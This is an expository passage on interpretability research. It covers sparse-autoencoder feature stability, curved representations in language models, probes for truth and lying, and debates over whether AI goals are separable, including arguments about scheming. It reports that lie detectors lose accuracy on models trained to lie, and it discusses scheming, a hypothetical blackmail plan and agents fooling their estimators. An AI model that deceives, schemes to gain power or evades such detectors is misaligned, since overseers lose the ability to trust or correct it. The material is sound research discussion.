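Gerasimov and colleagues next removed features and measured the damage. They removed four unstable features for each stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing stable features still damaged the reconstruction much more. It also worsened GPT-2's predictions much more when the team replaced the model's activations with the damaged reconstruction.

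Word fragments came up in 39% of the explanations of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often involved phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. GPT-5 could usually classify a feature as stable or unstable from its explanation alone.

So the features that matter most tend to be the ones that reappear. The unstable features aren't arbitrary either. The team took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and found that they also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. Different SAEs seem to find the same subspace (a flat region through the origin of activation space, such as a plane) but divide it up differently.

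The two-unit layer shows how this can happen. Suppose its activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE could rebuild every point from three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, using the two nearest to each point. Another could do the same with 60°, 180° and 300°. Both rebuild every point exactly and have the same average penalty, so training favours neither. Yet the closest directions in the two lists are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features.

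Gerasimov's team tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but SAE features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This confirms that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability, though the team doesn't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane, so it is less impressive that two SAEs agree on it. By a standard measure of effective size, the unstable features spanned about 60% as many dimensions as the layer has, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

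There is a mathematical reason not to expect a unique list. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a classical condition on how much the items in a list may overlap. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity between any two items, ignoring the sign. If μ is less than 1/(2k − 1), no vector can be written as a sum of k or fewer items in more than one way. Gerasimov's SAEs had k = 64, so μ would have to be below 1/127, or about 0.008. But any list of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, must contain a pair with a similarity of at least 0.035, so the condition can't guarantee uniqueness here. Many activations may still have only one good decomposition, since the condition is stricter than necessary.

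### Features in untrained networks

An SAE can also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automatic methods still produced plausible explanations for many of the features. This is probably because a random network's activations still reflect which words it received, as the untrained Othello-GPT's activations reflected the moves.

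Reappearance is a better sign than interpretability that a feature reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many explanations again scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. About half the features in the trained model reappear almost every time, and this is probably because of something the model learned. But stability isn't evidence that the model uses a feature, which is why the removal experiments matter.

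### Circles and curves

Some properties may not fit on a single direction. According to Leask and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 that together arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle suits the days because it puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. Moving forward a day is also the same rotation, about 51°, from any starting day.

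Identifying a day takes both axes of the circle. Tuesday, at 51°, and Sunday, at −51°, have the same horizontal position and differ only in the vertical one. If the network uses the circle, the natural unit is two-dimensional, and the strong linear hypothesis is false unless its defenders broaden "direction" to include planes. Smith considered such cases good evidence against the original idea and complained that people could always save it by defining "feature" more vaguely.

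Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a more complicated example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many texts limit each line to a fixed number of characters, and the model can predict where the line will break. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it has to keep a running count of the characters in the line. In one test, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, within the limit, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model correctly predicted "tin" when that was the next word, and a new line when the next word was "aluminum".

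A linear probe read the count from an early layer almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve that needed six dimensions and resembled a helix in three of them. Just as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase, a probe can succeed with one direction even when the network's representation uses several.

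Gurnee's team suggests that the curve is a compromise. Neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish on a straight line, but giving each of the 150 counts its own direction would use too many dimensions.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but made little difference otherwise. In the aluminium example, replacing the part of the activations in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The team also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that interfere with the counting.

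Ten of the 10 million features in a relative of the SAE covered this curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two or three were active at most points. The curve could be reconstructed closely from these ten features. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, and say the count can be described either as ten features or as one position on a curve.

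Curves describe some computations more simply than features do. To detect the end of a line, the model compares the character count with the line's width, which is also represented as a curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain. In terms of features, the same operation becomes a long list of interactions between pairs. The rotation would fail if the counts were arranged differently, so it is better evidence that the layout itself plays a role in the computation than anyone has for the hippocampal map.

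The features were still useful for finding the mechanism. The team had first tried probes but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, much as researchers studying Othello-GPT did when they looked for black and white discs. The team used the list of features to correct this mistake.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) applied the same analysis to another model and again found a helix-like curve, in which two components rotate as the count grows and a third rises almost steadily.

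Bhalla and colleagues report similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours. They call these shapes manifolds, though they say the word is partly convention and "partly hope". Any activations that change gradually with temperature will trace a smooth curve, so finding one isn't surprising. The team got better evidence by moving the activations step by step from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, which changed the probabilities of the model's answers smoothly too.

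They also examined how SAEs represent such shapes. In the ideal case, a small fixed group of features covers the whole shape, as three directions cover a circle. Alternatively, each feature covers one stretch, as in the character count. The SAEs they tested on real models mostly fell between these two cases, with many redundant features, only some of which were specific to one stretch. This would explain why features can look like unrelated detectors. It would also explain why turning up a single feature often works poorly, since doing so pushes the activations off the curve into states the network doesn't normally enter.

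One remedy is to look for groups of features. Bhalla's team built a method that records which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, then groups them without labels. On artificial data, it recovered the shapes the team had put in, even when the individual features were fragmented. On a language model, it found shapes the team already knew about and some new ones. They warn that the method is unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

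### Directions, subspaces or shapes

Single directions are partly reproducible. In GPT-2, about half the features of a TopK SAE reappear in almost every training run, and those features account for most of the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that features are only artefacts of the method. But the share changes with the type and size of the SAE, so GPT-2 has no definite number of features, and each run's list will include some that are missing from the next.

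Subspaces are more reproducible than the unstable directions inside them, but they are less informative. Two SAEs can find the same subspace without showing which distinctions the network represents within it. For example, the same plane can contain either a circle representing the days of the week or three unrelated features in superposition. Activations fall all the way around the circle in the first case and mostly along three lines in the second.

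Shapes can supply that missing information. The character count suggests that they may also recur across models, whereas an SAE's individual features don't reliably recur even within one model. The count is separable from the rest of what the model represents, because the six dimensions affect line breaks and little else, but it doesn't divide further into a fixed set of parts. Treating the whole curve as a unit may therefore be a correct way to decompose this property, while splitting the curve into features may only be convenient.

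It is much less clear how far this extends. Researchers found the clearest shapes by starting with a quantity they could already measure, such as a number of characters or a day of the week. Gurnee and colleagues say that the method takes a lot of resources and is hard to apply to concepts that don't vary along a known scale. The Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious scale, and for now the best description of how Claude 3 Sonnet represented it is a single direction on a list of 34 million.

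## Truth directions: whether language models have beliefs that can be read

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can show that a model is processing something about the bridge, but not whether the model takes the bridge to be in San Francisco or in Rome. To believe something is to take it to be true, so many researchers have looked for an internal state that differs depending on whether a model takes the statement it is reading to be true or false. With such a state, they could find out what a model believes by giving it a statement and reading the state, even if the model would answer differently when asked.

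### Fitting a direction to true and false statements

Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record one layer's activations at the end of the statement, because earlier tokens can't carry information about words that come after them. They then fit a probe that separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for Meta's LLaMA-2 models with simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Their preferred probe subtracts one average from another:

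θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements, and μ⁻ is the average for false ones. To classify a new statement, one multiplies its activations by θ, entry by entry, and adds the results. If the data are centred on zero, a positive total means "true".

### A search without labels

Labels restrict this method to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by relying on logic, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one version that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No". The two versions always differ in their last word, so the team subtracted the average "Yes" activations from the first and the average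 "No" activations from the second, hoping that the main remaining difference would be truth. A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from simply outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of almost 0 however unsure the model is, so the probe's output doesn't measure the model's confidence.

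Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with examples of questions answered incorrectly, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's stayed high, at 83.8%. The probe seemed to offer a way to read a model's knowledge independently of its answers.

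### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt CCS and a second method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small non-linear probes on labelled statements. They used a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for the labelled method in the model's last layer:

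| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated, after training on other topics without negations | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Negated, after training that included the originals and negations from the other topic | 52.6% | 56.7% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The last row is a weaker test than it looks, because for the scientific facts only about 3% of the training statements were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that more negated statements would probably have helped.

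CCS did no better, with accuracies between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, its probe gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had achieved a low loss by detecting negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the averages to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness: removing the most prominent difference between the two versions of a statement doesn't guarantee that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

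Marks and Tegmark suggest why a labelled probe can score below 50%. A model may also represent how closely the things in a statement are associated, as Paris is with France. Suppose a layer has one unit for truth and another for association, and association has twice the effect:

| Statement | Truth | Association | Reading, trained on first two | Reading, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
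| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −6 | 2 |

With only the first two statements, the averages differ by (2, 4), and the probe gets both negated statements wrong. With all four, association cancels out, the averages differ by (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. Adding opposite statements to the training data also made probes of real models more accurate on other topics. *Truth is Universal*, which also addresses the negation problem, reports a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The early probes failed on "not" because they used the wrong direction, so their failures don't rule out a truth direction.

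### Properties that coincide with truth

Adding negations rules out one alternative to truth that a successful probe might be tracking, but others are harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". Researchers have to use settled, uncontroversial facts to label the training data correctly, and for such facts these properties almost always coincide with truth. Labelling errors can even favour an alternative. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data labelled as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but doubtful.

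Logic doesn't exclude these rivals either. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is 1. So a probe for "true and commonly believed" can meet CCS's consistency requirement just as well as a probe for truth.

The rival explanation that truth probes detect likely text rather than true text is easier to test, because researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to text. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (r = 0.85). In the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on statements whose likelihood didn't match their truth.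 The truth probes must therefore use something besides likelihood. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" in the same way.

This is the disjunction problem again, with an extra difficulty. To separate the model's beliefs from popular opinion, a researcher would test the probe on statements that most people get wrong. But if the probe classifies a popular misconception as true, it may be tracking popular opinion, or the model may believe the misconception too. Only the model's behaviour on tasks where believing the misconception would change the result could distinguish these possibilities.

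A probe can also track truth without reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about which shares will rise. That person can predict the market by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions and will keep buying the wrong shares.

### Four standards, applied to one probe

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One of Marks and Tegmark's best probes is a useful test case. They trained it on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 using only number comparisons, half with "larger than" and half with "smaller than".

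Accuracy requires the state to be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. In the same way, an interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, and works out their mistakes later. The number probe does well on accuracy, correctly classifying more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. However, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in those statements, so the probe's score alone doesn't show which of the two it detects.

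A coherent state should represent a statement and its negation as having opposite truth values, and paraphrases as having the same one. It should also be consistent across combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true "larger than" statements lie in the opposite direction from true "smaller than" ones, so a probe trained on one kind should reverse the labels on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model they lie in the same direction, and the number probe passes this part of the test. Combinations are less certain, because Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences work better in later layers. The model may need to compute whether each half of a sentence is true before it can do so for the whole.

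Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work for every topic. A probe trained on numbers also works for Spanish vocabulary, which is encouraging. But in some layers of the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations are at right angles, and they line up only in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein regard such results as weak evidence against uniformity. They also say that this standard is pragmatic, since a model could track truth differently for different topics. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state for a probe to find.

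The uncle's reversed tips fail the standard of use. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a probe's direction by adding it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, subtracting it for true ones, and checking whether the model then labelled the statements differently. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the figure for false statements to 0.3, it has covered 0.9 of the 1.4 gap, a score of 0.64. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones.

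| Direction added or subtracted | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|
| From the number probe | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| From the probe for likely text | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is good evidence that the model uses this direction. But the second row shows that a direction for likely text was just as good at making falsehoods seem true, although it was a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation between truth and likelihood in this test may explain the result, but they list it as an unanswered question.

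The test is also narrow, because the prompt asked only for a label of "TRUE" or "FALSE". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, in which a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. While it does this, an experimenter shifts its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If that state is a belief, the model should now recommend the newspaper. They point out that nobody yet has comprehensive tests of this kind, because researchers don't know enough about how models turn beliefs into text.

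By these standards, the number probe reads something fairly belief-like, but different from the beliefs that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind. The direction marks the statement the model is currently processing as true or false, and the same direction serves for all statements. What the model has learned about Paris or umbrellas is stored in its weights, and a truth direction doesn't show whether those lasting beliefs are separate from one another.

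### Larger models, and models trained to lie

Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better between topics in larger models. *Did You Lie* (2026) reports a similar trend for lie detectors, which determine whether a model is asserting something it takes to be false. When the researchers prompted models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

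The result was very different for 13 reasoning models that the researchers had trained to lie, after confirming from the models' written reasoning what they held to be true. For detectors that used activations or word probabilities, median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies in the original models to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. This doesn't show whether the truth direction itself had changed, because the detectors may have been relying on some other sign of prompted lying, such as the instruction to lie, which a model trained to lie doesn't need.

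Probes can be useful for studying beliefs, but reading a model's activations isn't automatically better evidence than asking it a well-chosen question. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked models, including some they had trained to lie, to classify their own statements as truthful or not. This method scored 0.82 on average, where the score is the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement. Their best technique, which asked a version of the model trained to be honest, scored 0.88.

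Some of the difficulty may come from assuming that a model treats every statement as either true or false. A model might have no belief about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a two-way probe must still classify the statement as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two categories.

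### Propositional interpretability

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious aim, which he called propositional interpretability: explaining what an AI system does in terms of its propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or suspecting that something is so. One goal he proposed was "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes as it works. An entry might show that a customer-service model believes a parcel is lost and intends to offer a refund.

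None of the methods described so far could produce such a log. A truth probe can only classify statements that the researcher has thought to test. A sparse autoencoder can suggest topics that nobody thought of, but a list containing "parcel", "customer" and "lost" doesn't specify who has lost what. It also doesn't show whether the model believes the parcel is lost, doubts it, or is only repeating the customer's complaint. A model's written reasoning does contain whole propositions, but Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model could justify a hiring decision with reasons unrelated to how it made the decision.

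A complete log would also have to include lasting beliefs that the model isn't currently using, and it isn't clear how many of these there are. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris presumably also believes that it isn't in Rome, in Oslo or on the Moon, and most of these beliefs are probably tacit.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have such attitudes at all. They divide the question into whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the conditions of all the leading theories of representation. Probes show that activations carry information about the world, and interventions show that outputs depend on it. Studies of world models suggest that models can reason with their representations. Representations of colours and directions mirror the structure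 of what they stand for, and training is a process of selection somewhat like evolution.

This is a strong case that language models contain representations, but the evidence for different conditions comes from different studies. For example, the evidence about information includes the board squares in Othello-GPT, while the evidence about structure concerns colours and directions. It doesn't follow that any one state meets all five conditions, let alone that such a state is a belief.

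Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether language models have dispositions to act. Most theories hold that beliefs and desires together guide what someone does, so the two ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. If models lack these dispositions, they could represent a great deal about the world without believing any of it in the ordinary sense.

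### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. They started from these states rather than from representations of truth, and worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let h_ℓ be the activations in layer ℓ at one token, and h_final the activations in the last layer at that token or a later one. If a researcher makes a tiny change to h_ℓ, the last layer changes too. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that records how much each entry of h_final changes for each entry of h_ℓ. Gurnee's team averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts:

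J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The team's Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's activations by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual last step for choosing words to rank every word in its vocabulary. In a single text, a state might raise the probability of "Spanish" for a reason specific to that text. Averaging across texts picks out states that tend to make the model output "Spanish" whatever the text. Each word has its own direction in each layer, and the team calls the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to produce J-space.

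The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. It can hold about 25 active words, but many are redundant, and they seem to amount to only about six ideas. When Gurnee's team asked the model to compute 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. The running character count that Claude uses to break lines is normally absent from the J-space, but it appears there when a task requires the model to reason about it.

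The team tested these states by intervening on them. To swap two words, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along each word's direction, then exchanged the two values and left the rest of the activations unchanged. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

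In another experiment, they removed the strongest J-space contents. The model kept most of its basic abilities, including fluent writing, but did worse on tasks that required flexible reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new contents from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

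Global workspace theory, which gives the paper its name, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference between unconscious and conscious processing with adjusting one's posture and planning where to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs several functions of such a workspace. They say the model can report the J-space's contents, hold them in mind and use them in different tasks, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They do not claim that Claude has the brain's separate processors or its loops of activity, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

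Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but they note other differences. The J-space has no units of its own, because its directions share units with everything else in the layer. They also think it has not yet been fully shown that contents enter the J-space all at once, as they do in the brain. Later analyses suggest that they do, since an ambiguous input remains ambiguous in early layers, while the J-space soon settles on one interpretation. These analyses are some of the better evidence that a network built from continuous quantities can behave as if it contained discrete items.

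The lens has two limits that matter for reading beliefs. First, there are more word directions than dimensions, so an activation can be decomposed into them in more than one way, as Gurnee's team acknowledges. Second, the lens produces words instead of propositions. When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud". These words suggest that the model had detected something wrong, but they don't show what it represented as fake.

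The Spanish experiment raises a harder problem for logging a model's beliefs. After the swap, the model said and inferred that the passage was in French, but it wrote as if the passage were in Spanish. A log based on its answers and inferences would therefore record a different belief about the language than a log based on its writing. The information that guided its writing was evidently separate from the information that guided its reasoning, and it isn't obvious which should count as what the model believed.

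## Goals: whether an AI's aims are a separate part of it

Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry will take one only if they want to stay dry. Predicting what a system will do therefore requires knowing something about its goals as well as its beliefs, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system might pursue goals nobody intended. Unlike a belief, a goal can't be false, only unfulfilled, but researchers can still ask whether some state inside the system represents the goal, whether the system uses that state to choose its actions, and whether anyone could change that state without changing the rest of the system.

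In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett reported a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early". The early queen resulted from how the program's many explicit representations worked together. We can say the program "wants" to get its queen out, but this goal is tacit, like the rules of arithmetic in the pocket calculator.

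### A goal slot and an engine

A satnav, by contrast, stores the driver's destination in one place, and a route planner works out how to get there. The same planner is used for every destination. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, calls the two parts of such a system a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". In an AI, the engine would include its picture of the world, its ability to reason about means and ends, and its other skills. Carlsmith observes that when people compare AIs with different goals, they usually imagine that training changes only what is in the slot.

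Part of this picture goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Since the definition is about what happens inside a system, two systems could behave identically when only one was an optimizer.

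Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its weights. Hubinger's team worried that training might produce a network that is also an optimizer, with an objective of its own. They imagine training an agent in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which it had learned. This is the disjunction problem applied to goals. They also distinguish the objective that the agent's search actually uses from its "behavioural objective", which an observer would infer from its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

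Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicit objective but not a goal slot, since an explicit objective could still be too entangled with a specialised search to be swapped for another. They also assume that search will give a system coherent objectives, though they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Counting possible goals

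The idea that an AI's goals are a separate part of it matters most in arguments about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can gain power later. One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it pursue that goal afterwards. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore earn high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

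In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the same reasoning to overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add, and the number of ways to answer them all while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Hardly any of these ways get most of the other sums right, so counting would lead us to expect the network to overfit, but such networks usually learn to add. Networks can overfit badly, since other researchers deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

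Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating the six faces of a die as equally likely works well, but treating every angle at which it could land as equally likely would wrongly predict that dice often balance on their corners.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle only to whatever is explanatorily basic. If an AI's goal is a basic part of it that explains its behaviour, we might be able to count goals but not behaviours, and the argument about scheming would hold even though the one about overfitting fails. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this way "goal realism". They defend "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many rules of thumb for particular situations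 and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. If they are right, counting goals is only an indirect way of counting behaviours.

One of their reasons for rejecting goal realism is that keeping goals separate is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that an engine able to serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current one, and can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. For example, a satnav that only ever had to find the airport could store one turn for each junction and wouldn't need a planner. This is a good reason to doubt that training on a narrow task will produce a separate goal slot. The argument is weaker for AI systems that people train to do thousands of different tasks on request.

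In the comments under the essay, defenders of counting replied that a sensible count gives simpler possibilities more weight and so doesn't predict overfitting. A critic answered that the argument then depends on simplicity rather than counting. The critic also mentioned an agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. It learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. The critic seems right that we need to know which goals training favours, and a count of possible goals can't establish that.

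### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective may not be the system's goal in any interesting sense. They imagine a hospital system that prompts a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate.

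Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose that 90% of the suggested plans are ordinary operations, 9.9% are unusually cautious operations, and 0.1% tell the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. The classifier estimates the chance of a lawsuit at 2%, 1% and 0.1% respectively. The system will then choose each kind of plan this often:

| Plans suggested (N) | Ordinary operation | Cautious operation | Cleaning only |
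|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The objective is the same in every row, but it has no effect when N is 1, makes the hospital more careful when N is 10, and almost stops it from operating when N is 5,000. Belrose and Pope conclude that the inner objective acts more like an adjustment to what the language model would have suggested than like the system's true goal. They add that even a huge N wouldn't produce scheming, such as a plan to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training on past medical plans would lead it to give such a plan an extreme score.

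But with a powerful enough search, as in the bottom row, the objective explains nearly everything the system does, as long as we describe it as minimising the classifier's estimate and not as avoiding lawsuits. So the example is better evidence that an objective may not match its label than that the objective is irrelevant. Alex Turner similarly argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that if an agent picks whichever plan gets the highest estimate of how many diamonds it will produce, the agent cares about high estimates instead of diamonds. Such an agent, he says, will look for plans that fool the estimator. He thinks an agent could value diamonds in a less centralised way, for example through a learned routine that proposes going to a diamond whenever one is near.

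### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith agrees that AIs may not have goal slots. He calls goal-directedness "clean" if one can separate the goal from the machinery for achieving it, and "messy" if it emerges from a tangle of local rules of thumb, impulses and desires. In a messy system, goals are hard to tell apart from skills or beliefs. He admits that the distinction isn't fully clear to him and treats it as a matter of degree.

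He suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can often work out how to do a new task, which suggests a general engine. But someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency trading.

In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith defends a looser version of the counting argument. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't go to a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he went golfing last week, in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, wouldn't change that. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the absence of overfitting doesn't justify confidence that an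 AI isn't a schemer, unless it also shows that training disfavours schemers.

He also thinks reductionism leaves something out. When he books a flight to New York because he wants to go there, a good explanation of the booking has to mention his representation of that goal. This is a convincing example of an explicit goal, but the goal is temporary, so it doesn't require a permanent goal slot. It may have come from a tangle of longer-lasting concerns that he has never put into words.

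Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Belrose and Pope, has also denied that his concern assumes a goal slot. He expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of interconnected parts with no separate goal. He is worried because nobody knows how to make such a mind aim at anything in a stable way, since its eventual behaviour depends on how it resolves its internal conflicts. He expects a vastly superhuman AI, however, to act as though it had a particular goal, and guesses that it would also be cleanly organised inside. He thinks that by then it wouldn't let anyone change the goal.

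### Which risk arguments need a goal slot

If an AI's goals are tacit, a premise of the strict counting argument is false, because there is no basic goal to count. It also becomes less plausible that scheming could begin in the way often described, where a tiny change to the weights alters the goal and the AI immediately starts using its abilities to pursue the new one. Carlsmith points out that turning a messy system into a schemer might require broad changes to its habits, tastes and patterns of attention.

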